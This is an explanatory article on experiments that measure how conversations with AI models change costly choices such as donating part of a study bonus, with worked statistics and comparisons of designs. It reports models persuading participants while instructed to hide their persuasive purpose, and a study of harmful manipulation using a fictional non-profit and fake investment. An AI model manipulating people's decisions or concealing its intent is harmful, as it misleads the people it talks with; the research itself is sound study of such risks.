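# Donation and bonus-forfeiture experiments as measures of how AI conversation changes costly behaviour

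## How a donation experiment with a chatbot works

A donation experiment with a chatbot is a randomised study in which paid participants talk with a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and then decide whether to give up part of their payment, usually to a charity. Researchers compare donations after a persuasive conversation with donations after an unrelated one. Most earlier work on AI persuasion asked people for their opinions before and after a chat. Reporting a new opinion costs people nothing, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and several universities included choices about real money, even if only pennies, in their studies of 2025 and 2026.

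### One participant's path

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of this kind of study, with a simple procedure and a large sample. A participant signs up through Prolific, a website where researchers pay members of the public to take part in studies. She earns about £12 an hour in base pay plus a £1 bonus, and the experiment measures what she does with the bonus.

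Before any conversation, the participant rates from 0 to 100 how much she supports Save the Children and how willing she would be to donate to it. The researchers also record her age and political leaning. People differ a great deal in generosity, so an analysis that accounts for these initial differences can detect a smaller effect.

The software then randomly assigns her, as she arrives, to one of three kinds of partner. The first is Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model instructed to win a donation by giving concrete facts about what individual gifts achieve. The second is a professional canvasser from a British fundraising firm. The third, used as the control, is an AI that chats about a neutral, non-political subject. Nobody tells her whether her partner is a human or a machine. The two sides take strict turns, up to a maximum of ten, and she can leave after the second. The typical persuasive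 conversation lasted five turns and ten minutes.

Afterwards she can give any amount of her £1, from none to all of it, to Save the Children, and she keeps the rest. She also rates her partner on things such as how strong the arguments were.

A study like this usually ends with a debriefing, in which the researchers explain what they were doing. This matters more than usual here because participants may not have known that anyone was trying to persuade them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told the models not to reveal their persuasive purpose, and debriefed every participant. The control group used the same chat window to discuss fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners.

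A control conversation that doesn't mention the charity matches the groups on time spent, typing and the novelty of talking to a model. But only the persuaded group hears about the charity during the conversation, so if that group gives more, the difference is the combined effect of the facts, the arguments and being asked.

### Reading the numbers

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in giving to the conversation. Some participants are generous, short of money, or already donating every month, and a random draw spreads them about evenly across the groups. Without the conversations, the groups should therefore give about the same on average. If they give different amounts, either the conversations or chance caused the gap, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce one that large. The difference between the groups' average donations is the treatment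 effect. Researchers cannot calculate this effect for each person, because they cannot observe what the same participant would have given after the other conversation.

The numbers below are invented. Two hundred people each have a £1 bonus, and half of them talk with a persuading model.

| | Persuading chat | Control conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 100 |
| Gave something | 60 | 40 |
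| Gave nothing | 40 | 60 |
| Total given | £36 | £20 |
| Average gift per participant | 36p | 20p |
| Average gift among givers | 60p | 50p |

The treatment effect on donations is 36p minus 20p, or 16p. Because the bonus is £1, that is also 16 percentage points (pp) of the bonus. Saying "points" avoids confusion with the relative increase in donations, which is 80%. The share of people who give rises from 40% to 60%, an effect of 20 pp. With only 100 people in each group, this estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 6 to 34 pp.

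Some researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of giving are the number who gave divided by the number who did not. They are 60/40 = 1.5 after the persuading chat and 40/60 = 0.67 after the control conversation. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference. Only one and a half times as many people gave (60 against 40), so the ratio should not be read as "more than twice as many people gave". A reader also cannot work out from the ratio how many people gave in the control group. If only 5% of that group had given, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to 10.6%, a gain of less than 6 pp. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, summarise participants' commitments of money as odds ratios against a group that had no AI conversation. Their appendix gives the counts, which a reader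 needs to work out how many more people committed money.

In the last row of the table, givers gave 10p more after the persuading chat than after the control conversation. This difference can't be read as the chat's effect on givers' generosity, because the 60 givers in the persuading chat's column probably include people who would have given nothing after the control conversation. The row therefore compares two different sorts of people, even though participants were randomly assigned.

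In the Save the Children experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI raised donations by 21.3 pp over the control conversation (confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21 pence per participant. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found a rise of 4.9 pp, or about 8 pence. A point was worth one penny in the first experiment, but between half a penny and four pence in the second, because the bonus varied at random from £0.50 to £4. The models in the second experiment were also instructed to persuade people to sign a petition rather than to donate, and the donation went to the organisation behind the petition, so the two figures measure the effects of different persuasion tasks.

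These comparisons are valid only if the groups stay as they were randomly assigned. If a pushy model irritates the least generous participants so much that they leave, the remaining group will look more generous even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers therefore report how many people leave after assignment. In the Save the Children experiment, 3.5% of participants left between meeting their partner and choosing a donation, with no detectable difference between the groups. A loss that small and even could hardly produce an effect of 21 percentage points.

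### The charity dictator game

The donation choice comes from the dictator game of experimental economics. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how to split it with an anonymous second player, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would keep all of it, but many participants give some away. Eckel and Grossman (1996), in *Altruism in Anonymous Dictator Games*, replaced the second player with a charity, the American Red Cross, and found that people gave more. The chatbot studies use this charity version and add a conversation with a chatbot before the decision.

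Players in a dictator game can choose only how much to give, so keeping everything is the least generous option. An old worry is that people may give a little just to avoid it. Economists have tested this by also letting players take money from the recipient, and generosity toward an anonymous partner then falls substantially. *On the interpretation of giving in dictator games* (*Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, 2023) reproduced that fall, then tried the same change with a charity as the recipient. People gave to the charity just as often as they did without the option to take, the average and median gifts were similar, and the most common choice was to give the entire sum. Gifts to charities seem less sensitive than gifts to strangers, at least to this one change in the options.

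Economists also want such a choice to be incentive-compatible, meaning that participants do best for themselves by choosing what they really prefer. A researcher can arrange this in a quiz by paying for right answers, but a decision about giving has no right answer, as Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Their participants divided a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, some after discussing it with a chatbot or another person.

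Researchers can avoid this problem by carrying out whatever the participant chooses. Suppose she would most like to keep 70p of her £1 and give 30p. If she enters any other amount, such as 50p or 0p, she ends up with a split she likes less, so her best choice is to enter 30p. The same holds when the money is only a prize she might win, provided that her choice doesn't affect her chance of winning and the researchers pay out as she decided.

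A participant who suspects that no money will be paid has no reason to answer truthfully, so Maier and colleagues told everyone that the lottery was real and that the study involved no deception.

An incentive-compatible donation task can show how people prefer to split the money, but not why. One participant might give 50p because she cares about children with malaria, and another because she wants the researchers to think well of her. Both have chosen the split they want at that moment, and the recorded gift is the same.

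### Two experiments without AI

Philosophers and psychologists used the same measure to test written appeals before it was used with chatbots. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his collaborators had found that a moving story about a child could raise donations, while their own philosophical arguments repeatedly failed to. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reported four experiments in which every version with a story raised gifts, by about $1 out of $10, but only some of the versions with an argument alone did. The collaborators may just have been bad at writing arguments, so in October 2019 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman announced *Philosophy Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for an argument that would get research participants to donate, split equally between the winner and a charity of the winner's choice. The rules excluded storytelling,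 real individuals and vivid description.

The organisers tested 20 of the entries on about 2,500 people and took the best five into a final round. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, by Brodie, Nemirow and colleagues, describes that round. In it, 2,161 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read either one of the five arguments or a control passage from a school physics book. Each then learned that 10% of participants would receive an extra $10 and, before knowing whether they would get it, decided how much of it they would give to one of six charities.

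All five arguments raised the average donation, to between $3.32 and $3.98, compared with $2.58 after the physics passage used as a control. The prize went to Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer, who asked readers what they would pay to save their own child from going blind, then pointed out how cheaply a donation can prevent blindness in a poor country. The final round used new data, so lucky scores in the first round cannot explain why the arguments outperformed the control. Chance could easily explain which argument won, though, because the five did not differ detectably from one another.

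A follow-up with 8,982 participants covered all 90 arguments the researchers had gathered. Arguments did better when they mentioned children, named the specific impact of a gift or stressed that a small sum does a lot of good. Appeals to the reader's self-interest were among the features that predicted giving least well. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the final round because the researchers randomised which argument each person read, but not which features appeared together in an argument.

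In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2020), Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues compared a philosophical argument for donating with an emotional appeal. They recruited 1,260 American adults through Prolific, paid each $1.50 and entered them in a draw for $100. One group read a version of Singer's "shallow pond" argument that anyone would save a child drowning in front of them, and that a child far away matters just as much. They also read that evolution may explain why the nearby child moves us more. Another group saw an appeal built around a photograph of a single child in need. Two more groups got both appeals, in opposite orders, and a control group got neither. All participants were asked how much of the $100 they would donate if they won.

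The control group offered $35.66 on average, compared with $41.83 for the group given the argument and $45.51 for the group given the photograph. Combining the two produced no detectable further increase, with averages of $47.40 when the argument came first and $43.94 when the photograph did. Between 81% and 87% of each group gave something, so most of the difference came from the size of the gifts. Donations clustered at $0, $50 and $100.

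The evidence for the argument on its own is weaker than the headline suggests. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only evidence of an increase. If the argument had no effect, the chance of a result at least this favourable on their main test would be 3.6%. Allowing for an effect in either direction would double that to about 7%, above the customary 5% limit, though a second test based on ranks would still fall just under it. The researchers also excluded 285 people for careless or very hasty answers. They did this after those people had read the appeals, which can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. The remaining groups were nearly equal in size, from 187 to 200 people, so any bias is probably slight.

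### What the donation leaves open

Participants in this last experiment also answered questions about their feelings. Those who had seen an appeal reported being more upset than the control group. Donations differed significantly across the groups, but reported sympathy for poor children and sense of a moral duty to help did not. A researcher who had asked only about sympathy and duty would have concluded that the appeals had little effect. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found a related mismatch with chatbots, where the versions that shifted opinions most were not the ones that led the most people to act.

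Donations can also change for reasons other than how much someone cares about the cause. Lindauer and colleagues addressed the objection that their participants gave because they sensed that the experimenters wanted them to. They replied that a charity appeal is itself a demand, and that complying with this one could cost participants money. That is a fair answer for a fundraiser, who needs the money whatever the motive. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether ten minutes with a chatbot changed what a person is willing to sacrifice, because the same 50p could come from a changed mind, a wish to please, or a bonus too small to be worth keeping.

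## Which choices are costly to the participant

A 50p donation is hard to interpret even when the money comes out of the participant's own bonus. Researchers who study AI persuasion also record choices where participants give up something other than money, or nothing at all, and often report them all as "behaviour". A donation, a petition signature and repeated clicking can then seem to measure the same thing.

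To decide whether a choice is costly, it is usually enough to ask what the participant loses compared with the other options on the screen. In the Save the Children experiment, a participant who gave 30p of her £1 bonus left with 70p instead of £1, so the gift cost her 30p. The cost doesn't include her base pay or the ten minutes she had already spent talking, because her choice could not change either.

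The comparison covers only the options on the screen because researchers can't observe what participants do later. Someone who gives 30p today may skip a donation she would otherwise have made tomorrow, which would make her overall cost less than 30p. But the researchers know what each option pays, so they can state the immediate cost exactly.

A choice can require participants to give up money, time, effort or privacy. Money is the easiest loss to interpret, because nearly everyone prefers having more of it and the researchers know the amount. Researchers can use the study's hourly pay as a rough estimate of the value of participants' time. People differ more in how much they mind making an effort or giving up privacy. For example, some people hate giving out an email address, while others do so readily.

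How much a choice costs the participant is separate from how much it helps anyone else. If the researchers are paying, she can send a charity £3 at no cost to herself. She can also give up a dollar that nobody else receives. A stake is real if money changes hands according to her choice, even if the money isn't hers.

### Giving up one's own bonus

Giving away part of a bonus is the clearest case of forfeiture, because the participant ends up with less money than she could have had. The amount can be very small. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which compared donation appeals by language models and by people, used a bonus of 10 cents, much less than the £1 in the Save the Children experiment. Participants could divide it among posts for different charities. Of 642 participants, 496 (77%) gave some of it away, and the average gift was 7 cents, which someone paid $12 an hour earns in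 21 seconds. The gift still passes the test, because the test only establishes that a choice has a cost, not that the cost is large enough for anyone to care about.

The recipient can also be another person instead of a charity. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants decide how much of $3 to send to another person, with a chatbot conversation as part of the task. This is one of ten tasks, and the researchers may pick it at random to determine both people's bonuses, so sending $1 costs the participant $1 only if they pick this task. If a chatbot made people send more, it would have changed how they treat a stranger, but this wouldn't show whether they would also give more to fight malaria.

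Sometimes the participant believes in a cost that the researchers have partly made up. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, people could give some of their bonus to a civic non-profit that did not exist. A participant who gave 40% thought she would keep only 60%, so to her the decision was the same as giving to a real charity. Her choice still measures what she was willing to sacrifice, because that depends on the cost she believed in when she chose. However, no outside organisation could benefit, and the method works only if participants believe the non-profit is real.

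### Dividing money between two charities

White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, asked 1,952 people to split $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which is reputed to be one of the most effective charities in the world. Before choosing, some participants had a personalised conversation with a language model that argued for the foundation, some read a fixed, model-written persuasive message, and some had a control conversation. Donations to the foundation were 46.6% higher after the personalised conversation and 28.7% higher after the fixed message than after the control conversation.

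These are relative increases, so they don't show how many cents moved. If the control group had given the foundation 40 cents of each dollar (an invented figure), a 46.6% rise would bring that to about 59 cents. A later preprint, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, appears to describe the same experiment with slightly different numbers (1,949 participants and a 45.9% increase from the conversation). It adds that people divided the dollar before and after the conversation or message, so researchers can see how each person's split changed.

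These choices cost the participants no money, so they don't count as forfeiture under the definition used here. Because a participant can't keep any of the dollar, she takes home the same amount whether she sends the foundation 10 cents or 90.

She may still find the choice difficult. Every cent for the foundation is a cent less for the favourite charity she picked, and someone whose favourite is the hospice that looked after her father might feel that more than losing 10 cents of her own. The stake is real, and the split can show which charity she wants to support, but not how much of her own money she would give up for either of them.

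This design is sensible for White and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a model could direct charitable money to where it does more good. If people could have kept the dollar, the result would also have depended on how generous they were. But the study's 46.6% can't be compared directly with the 21-point rise in donations to Save the Children, because a model could be very good at redirecting gifts but unable to get people to give more.

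*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) put both kinds of question to the same participants. After talking with a chatbot that had one of several personalities, participants said how much they would donate, from €0 to €10, to the Wildlife Protection Foundation, the charity the chatbot represented. They then divided €10 between that charity and one they preferred. The researchers used the first answer as their measure of persuasion. That seems right, because the second also depends on how attached participants are to their own charity. Even the first answer costs participants money only if the researchers deduct the donation from money they would otherwise keep.

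Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political action included a similar choice. Participants could leave money with the organisation behind the petition or redirect it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. Here too, redirecting the money cost them nothing.

### Clicking and signing

The same participants could raise money for the petition's organisation by clicking, at 3p per click up to a limit of 100 clicks, or £3. None of this money came out of their bonuses, so they gave up only effort and time.

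Participants earned about £12 an hour, or 20p a minute. Someone who clicks three times a second finishes all 100 clicks in 33 seconds, so she sends the organisation £3 for about 11p worth of her time. Donating £3 from her bonus would cost her the full £3, and only participants with the largest bonus, £4, could do it. A person who clicks 100 times and then keeps her whole bonus is therefore acting consistently. She may care about the cause and have noticed that clicking is a much cheaper way to help.

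Participants had to give up some privacy to sign the petition. A participant who said she was willing to sign could go to a separate web page, where she entered her first name, last name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and pressed a button. She could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only people who finished every step. This took more effort and disclosure than the petition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, where participants said whether they wanted to add an anonymous signature, which takes a few seconds.

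Giving a name and email address is more costly to some participants than to others. A committed supporter may be glad to get the updates, so part of the intended cost is a benefit to her. Others may agree with the campaign but refuse to identify themselves. One of the petitions opposed facial recognition, and people who worry about surveillance could plausibly be both its natural supporters and the least willing to hand over their details. If they declined to sign for that reason, it would look like a lack of support.

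Hackenburg and colleagues describe the behaviours they measured as "relatively low-cost". The signature is good evidence that a conversation can get people to complete a real political act, but it is still unknown how much money or time those people would give, or how much trouble they would take, for the same cause.

### Purchases and bets

Some participants give up a bonus because they expect something in return. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* included a task in which people could exchange part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. Those who did lost cash, but they were buying a product they expected to receive.

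In another task, participants could stake an extra bonus on an investment strategy, which could double it, leave it unchanged or halve it. The investment wasn't real, but participants didn't know that when they decided. Someone who staked £1 could gain £1 or lose 50p. If the three outcomes were equally likely, the stake would return £1.17 on average, so even a completely selfish person could reasonably invest the whole bonus. If more people invest after talking with a model, they may trust the strategy more or feel more comfortable with risk, and neither would mean that they had become more willing to make a sacrifice.

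When an option has an uncertain result, the test of whether choosing it is costly has to account for what the participant expected to gain as well as what she stood to lose.

### Giving up a sure dollar because of an AI's prediction

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) is a harder case. It turns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, into a game with real payments. Box A always contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. The participant can take both boxes or only Box B.

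Before she chooses, she learns that an AI system has already predicted what she will do. If it predicted that she would take only Box B, that box contains $3. If it predicted that she would take both, Box B is empty. She doesn't know the prediction, and nothing she does now can change what is in the box. Her possible payments are:

| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
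| She takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1 more, yet 41 of 100 participants took only Box B. In a comparison group of 100, where a random picker wheel determined the contents instead of an AI, 26 took only Box B. The 15-point gap is imprecise because the groups were small, but a second experiment with 601 people found a larger one. In that experiment, 42% to 45% gave up the dollar when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 15% with a random generator.

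There was no working predictor. In the first experiment the "AI" always predicted "only Box B", so that box always held $3, and each of the 41 people received $3 when they could have had $4. Across the two experiments, about 43% of people in the AI groups gave up the dollar, an average loss of 43 cents per person. Naito and Shirado express this loss as 10.7% of earnings if Box B is always full and 42.9% if it is always empty.

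Talking with the AI did not detectably change how many participants took only Box B. In the second experiment, some participants first exchanged eight messages with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to make them feel understood and predicted. Of these, 42% took only Box B, compared with 45% of those who just read that an AI had made a prediction. The experiment therefore shows only an effect of believing in an AI predictor.

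Taking only Box B and leaving the dollar is a forfeiture by a strict comparison of payments, since the other option always pays $1 more. But nobody receives the dollar, so generosity can't be the motive. One participant who took only Box B explained that this was to "hopefully get a $3 bonus rather than a $1", which sounds like a bet rather than a sacrifice.

Someone who makes the bet reasons roughly that if she is the kind of person who takes only Box B, the AI will have seen that, so the $3 is probably there. Decision theorists call this evidential reasoning, because she treats her choice as evidence about what is in the box. A causal reasoner would reply that the contents are already fixed, so she may as well take the extra dollar.

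Even for an evidential reasoner, taking only Box B pays more on average only if the AI is accurate enough. If *p* is the chance that it predicts her choice correctly, Box B alone is worth 3*p* dollars on average and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two-thirds. Participants in the second experiment put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, slightly below that threshold. At 62%, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14.

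Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between the accuracy ratings that the AI received from people who took only Box B and from the others. This suggests that the choice wasn't driven by a belief that the AI was well above two-thirds accurate, although an average of 62% means some people could have held that belief. The researchers argue that a person must also see her choice as tied to what she expected herself to do, and that people differ in this. A model that mixed causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices best, but only slightly better than one with evidential reasoning alone. People who reported a greater taste for risk were also more likely to take only Box B, which again suggests that the choice was a gamble.

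Some participants seem to have misunderstood the game, although all had passed a comprehension check. A few explained that they expected the AI to predict the safe option, so they did the opposite and took only Box B. But that prediction would have left Box B empty, and they would have got nothing. In the random groups, 15% to 26% left the dollar, which is also hard to explain except as confusion or a whim, because nothing there depended on what sort of person they were. Comparing the groups removes that background level of error, but not any extra confusion the AI story caused.

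This is best described as a bet that costs a dollar, and one that some people had misread. It shows that an AI can lead people to earn less without asking them to give anything up. The effect may not be specific to AI. In hypothetical scenarios, such as turning down a job interview because another employer had predicted whether they would look elsewhere, people made the equivalent choice 27% of the time when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction. Participants received a fixed payment, so nobody lost money by their choices.

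Losing money did not stop everyone from taking only Box B. Naito and Shirado had another group play five rounds against an "AI" that always predicted "both boxes", so anyone who took only Box B got nothing for that round. In the last round, 31% still took only Box B. That is about twice the 15% in the earlier random groups, although those people had played once, in a separate experiment.

### When a language model plays the donor

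If an experiment has no human participant, nobody can lose money. Even a human loses nothing by typing a promise to donate, and the cost arises only when the researchers deduct the money. Persuasion for Good, a well-known collection of conversations from 2019, came from an experiment in which one person tried to persuade another to donate part of a $2 payment to Save the Children. In one exchange reprinted in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), the persuader asks how much the other person will give, and the answer is "i will donate now 5 dl", apparently five dollars, which is more than the whole payment.

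Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, replaced the human donor with the language model GPT-6-Luna. It played 200 characters, each with a notional $2, while two other models took turns as the persuader. The persuader's instructions described the donation as coming out of the partner's payment. Between 85% and 97% of the conversations ended in a "donation", and the average was between 63 and 76 cents. Chen and colleagues state that no real financial transactions took place.

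Chen and colleagues used a simulated donor to compare ways of running the persuading model, which let them run 3,600 conversations under matched conditions. The best setup raised the average "donation" by 12% for one persuader and 4% for the other, compared with ordinary conversation in which the model reasons before each reply. They also noticed that totals tended to be lower when the persuader opened by mentioning less than $1. Each conversation ended at the first valid donation, so a small amount meant as a starting point could become the final one. Someone designing a human experiment might want to test whether opening with a small amount lowers donations.

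GPT-6-Luna has no bonus to take home, so the amounts in its replies, such as "$0.70", are not evidence about sacrifice. At best the simulation predicts what people would do, and someone has to check the prediction against real people. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* that simulated humans often fail to cover the breadth of human behaviour. They studied courtroom decisions, not donations, and found that stronger models matched historical verdicts better when given instructions based on equations for how people update their beliefs than when given written personas. Chen and colleagues used written personas for their donors.

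### The designs compared

The last column of this table gives the most direct interpretation of a difference between a persuaded group and a control group, assuming that participants understood the task and believed what the researchers told them.

| Design | Who pays | Who gains | What a shift would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving one's own bonus to a charity (Hackenburg and colleagues, Save the Children) | The participant, in money | The charity | People will give up more of their own money for this charity |
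| Sending part of one's own bonus to another person (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) | The participant, in money, if the researchers pick that task | The other person | People will give up more for a stranger |
| Splitting a fixed sum between two charities (White and colleagues) | The researchers | One charity, at the other's expense | People have changed their minds about which charity should get the money |
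| Clicking to raise money (Hackenburg and colleagues, political action) | The participant, in time and effort; the researchers, in money | The organisation | People will do more small work for the cause |
| Signing a petition with name and email address (Hackenburg and colleagues, political action) | The participant, in privacy and a little time | The campaign | More people will identify themselves as supporters |
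| Staking a bonus on an investment (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*) | The participant, if the investment does badly | The participant, if it does well | People trust the investment more or accept more risk |
| Leaving a sure $1 after an AI's prediction (Naito and Shirado) | The participant, in money | Nobody, although the participant hopes to | People reason differently about the prediction, or misread the game |
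| A language model playing the donor (Chen and colleagues) | Nobody | Nobody | The simulated donor writes different amounts |

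## What real money adds to stated attitudes

Researchers pay out real bonuses because agreeing with a chatbot costs participants nothing, while giving money to its cause leaves them poorer. If a conversation makes people give more, they can't be agreeing merely because agreement is free, so the extra money is better evidence of influence than a higher rating would be. This argument is mostly right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it first seems to.

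### The argument step by step

Agreeing costs participants nothing in nearly all of these studies, but that doesn't necessarily make their answers false. Most people have no reason to lie about whether they support a campaign to protect trees. Even when there is no penalty for exaggerating, people need a motive to do it, such as politeness or a guess about what the researchers hope to find.

Survey answers with no money at stake can also pick up lasting changes. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a review by the UK AI Security Institute that includes a 2025 experiment with 42,300 British adults. Each talked with one of 17 models about a political issue for about ten minutes, and opinions moved by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36% and 42% of that shift remained. Politeness towards the chatbot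 is a poor explanation for answers given a month later. Real money doesn't solve the problem of fading effects, because a donation made straight after a conversation may come from a feeling that fades within days.

Giving costs the participant something by definition when the gift comes out of her own bonus. The cost also gives researchers a unit of measurement. If she would have kept 50p after the control conversation but gives it away after the persuasive one, the persuasive conversation has made giving that 50p worth more to her than keeping it, whatever her reasons. A ten-point rise on a rating scale can't be interpreted this way, because nobody knows what ten points are worth to her.

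It is harder to show that real money gives better evidence than a hypothetical choice, because the experiments compare randomly assigned groups. If both groups exaggerate equally, some of the exaggeration cancels out when they are compared.

Economists have measured how much people overstate what they would pay when the payment is hypothetical. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) pooled 29 experiments and found an average overstatement by a factor of about three. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) included only studies that used the same method for hypothetical and real payments. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, although some ratios were far larger. *Accurately Measuring Willingness to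 Pay for Consumer Goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) put the overstatement for consumer goods at about 21%. These figures mostly concern payments for goods and public projects, so they don't show how much to correct hypothetical donations after a chat with an AI.

Suppose that, with real money, people would give 10p after a control conversation and 15p after a persuasive one. The invented figures below show what they might say they would give if the question were hypothetical.

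| How people exaggerate | Control conversation | Persuasive chat | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10p | 15p | 5p, or 50% |
| Everyone triples the amount | 30p | 45p | 15p, or 50% |
| Everyone adds 20p | 30p | 35p | 5p, or 17% |
| Only the persuaded group adds 20p | 10p | 35p | 25p, or 250% |

When everyone exaggerates, the researchers correctly conclude that the chat raised giving, though they may get the size wrong. The last row is more worrying because the effect looks five times too large, and the same exaggeration would produce a 20p effect even if the chat had done nothing. That row is also plausible for these experiments, because someone who has just discussed hungry children has more reason to sound generous than someone who has just discussed recycling. Sounding generous costs participants something when real money is involved, so real money is most useful when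 the persuasion itself could make people exaggerate.

A conversation may change people's opinions even if donations don't increase. A participant could become convinced that asylum seekers should be allowed to work and still prefer to keep her £1, perhaps because she doubts that the campaign would spend it well. So although an increase in giving is stronger evidence of influence than an increase in ratings, the lack of an increase in giving is weak evidence that nothing changed.

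### What people promised in 2019 and what they paid

The 1,017 conversations that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected on Mechanical Turk for *Persuasion for Good* allow a direct comparison between what people said at no cost and what they paid. Both partners were human, but later researchers reused the conversations to study persuasive AI. Wang, Shi and colleagues randomly made one partner the persuader and gave that person tips on how to persuade. The other partner knew only that they would discuss a charity.

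Each person had to take at least ten turns, and the researchers encouraged the pair to continue until they agreed. Afterwards each partner privately entered how much of their task payment to give to Save the Children. A participant could therefore promise a gift in the chat and keep the money without the other person finding out.

In the 300 conversations that the researchers labelled in detail, 236 of the people being persuaded agreed to donate. Of these, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had promised, and seven gave more. By these counts, 37% of those who promised gave nothing. The paper reports 43%, which would fit a total of about 205 people, so the exact share is uncertain. With either figure, counting promises as donations would have greatly overstated the persuaders' success.

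The promises were unusually easy to make, though. The conversation was supposed to continue until the two sides agreed, so saying yes was the simplest way to end it, and it also avoided refusing a stranger who had spent ten turns asking. A participant who rates a charity on a private screen after talking with a chatbot has less reason to exaggerate. The gap between promised and actual donations in 2019 shows how badly stated intentions can mislead, but the gap for an ordinary rating is probably smaller.

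Overall, 54% of the people being persuaded donated. Some would have donated anyway, and without a control conversation we can't tell how many. The closest comparison group is the persuaders, who could also donate, and 42% of them did. Since the researchers assigned the roles at random, the 12-point gap is unlikely to come from differences in generosity. But the persuaders had just argued for the charity, and some had offered to match their partner's gift. The gap therefore compares hearing an appeal with making one, and gives little evidence of how either affects donations compared with no appeal.

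The stakes were also small. The average donation was $0.35. In one conversation that Wang and colleagues print, the two participants treat 30 cents as the whole reward, although a later paper gives the payment as $2.

Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, re-examined all 1,017 conversations, using three language models to label each of the persuaders' 10,600 messages with one of 41 strategies or a label for ordinary conversation, such as a greeting. One of the models also rated how positive and how interested the other person sounded. These ratings come close to a measure of stated attitude, since people can sound keen without donating.

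People rated as sounding more positive and more interested were more likely to give. Among those who gave, however, the ratings had almost no linear relationship with the amount (correlations of 0.03 for positivity and 0.00 for interest), although a rank-based test found a weak link for positivity.

The finding about amounts needs caution. Petrova and colleagues report a mean donation of $2.17, about six times the original figure, and a mean of $4.05 among those who gave. Both accounts of the participants' payment put the total below $4.05, so some of the recorded donations probably never came out of anyone's pay. The share who gave, 53.6%, matches the original paper.

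The researchers learned surprisingly little from the persuaders' strategies about who would donate. When the persuader tried to make people feel guilty, 33% donated, compared with 56% in the other conversations. Guilt may put people off, but persuaders may also have turned to it after hearing a refusal. People donated more often when the persuader offered to match their gift (72% against 52%), but the persuader might have made the offer only once the other person seemed willing. To separate these explanations, researchers have to choose the strategy at random before the conversation begins.

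### Naming an amount that nobody pays

*The Bots of Persuasion* randomised the persuader's manner, but apparently with no real money at stake. Each of its 360 participants spent three minutes with one of eight chatbots, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then named an amount from €0 to €10 for the charity.

Participants seem not to have given up any real money. The researchers described the €10 as "virtual", participants received a flat £2.40 for taking part, and the wildlife charity was fictional. If participants understood that the €10 was virtual, their answers were hypothetical choices. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by contrast, participants thought their gifts to the invented non-profit would come out of their bonus.

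The amounts did not differ detectably across the eight personalities. Pessimistic chatbots drew slightly larger sums than optimistic ones, but the difference was only borderline significant and accounted for about 1% of the variation in amounts. An earlier study with the same lead author found that an optimistic manner led to more generous behaviour. Because every participant heard an appeal, the study can't show whether talking to any of these chatbots raised the amounts.

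Participants named slightly larger donations after talking with pessimistic chatbots, even though they rated these chatbots as less trustworthy and less competent and reported feeling markedly worse afterwards. The researchers suggest that people may have offered more to relieve a bad mood, which psychologists call negative-state relief. This is plausible, but no real money was paid. A participant could name €8 for displaced animals and feel better at no cost. If she had to pay with her own money, she would have to decide whether the relief was worth €8, and the small advantage of the pessimistic chatbots could easily disappear.

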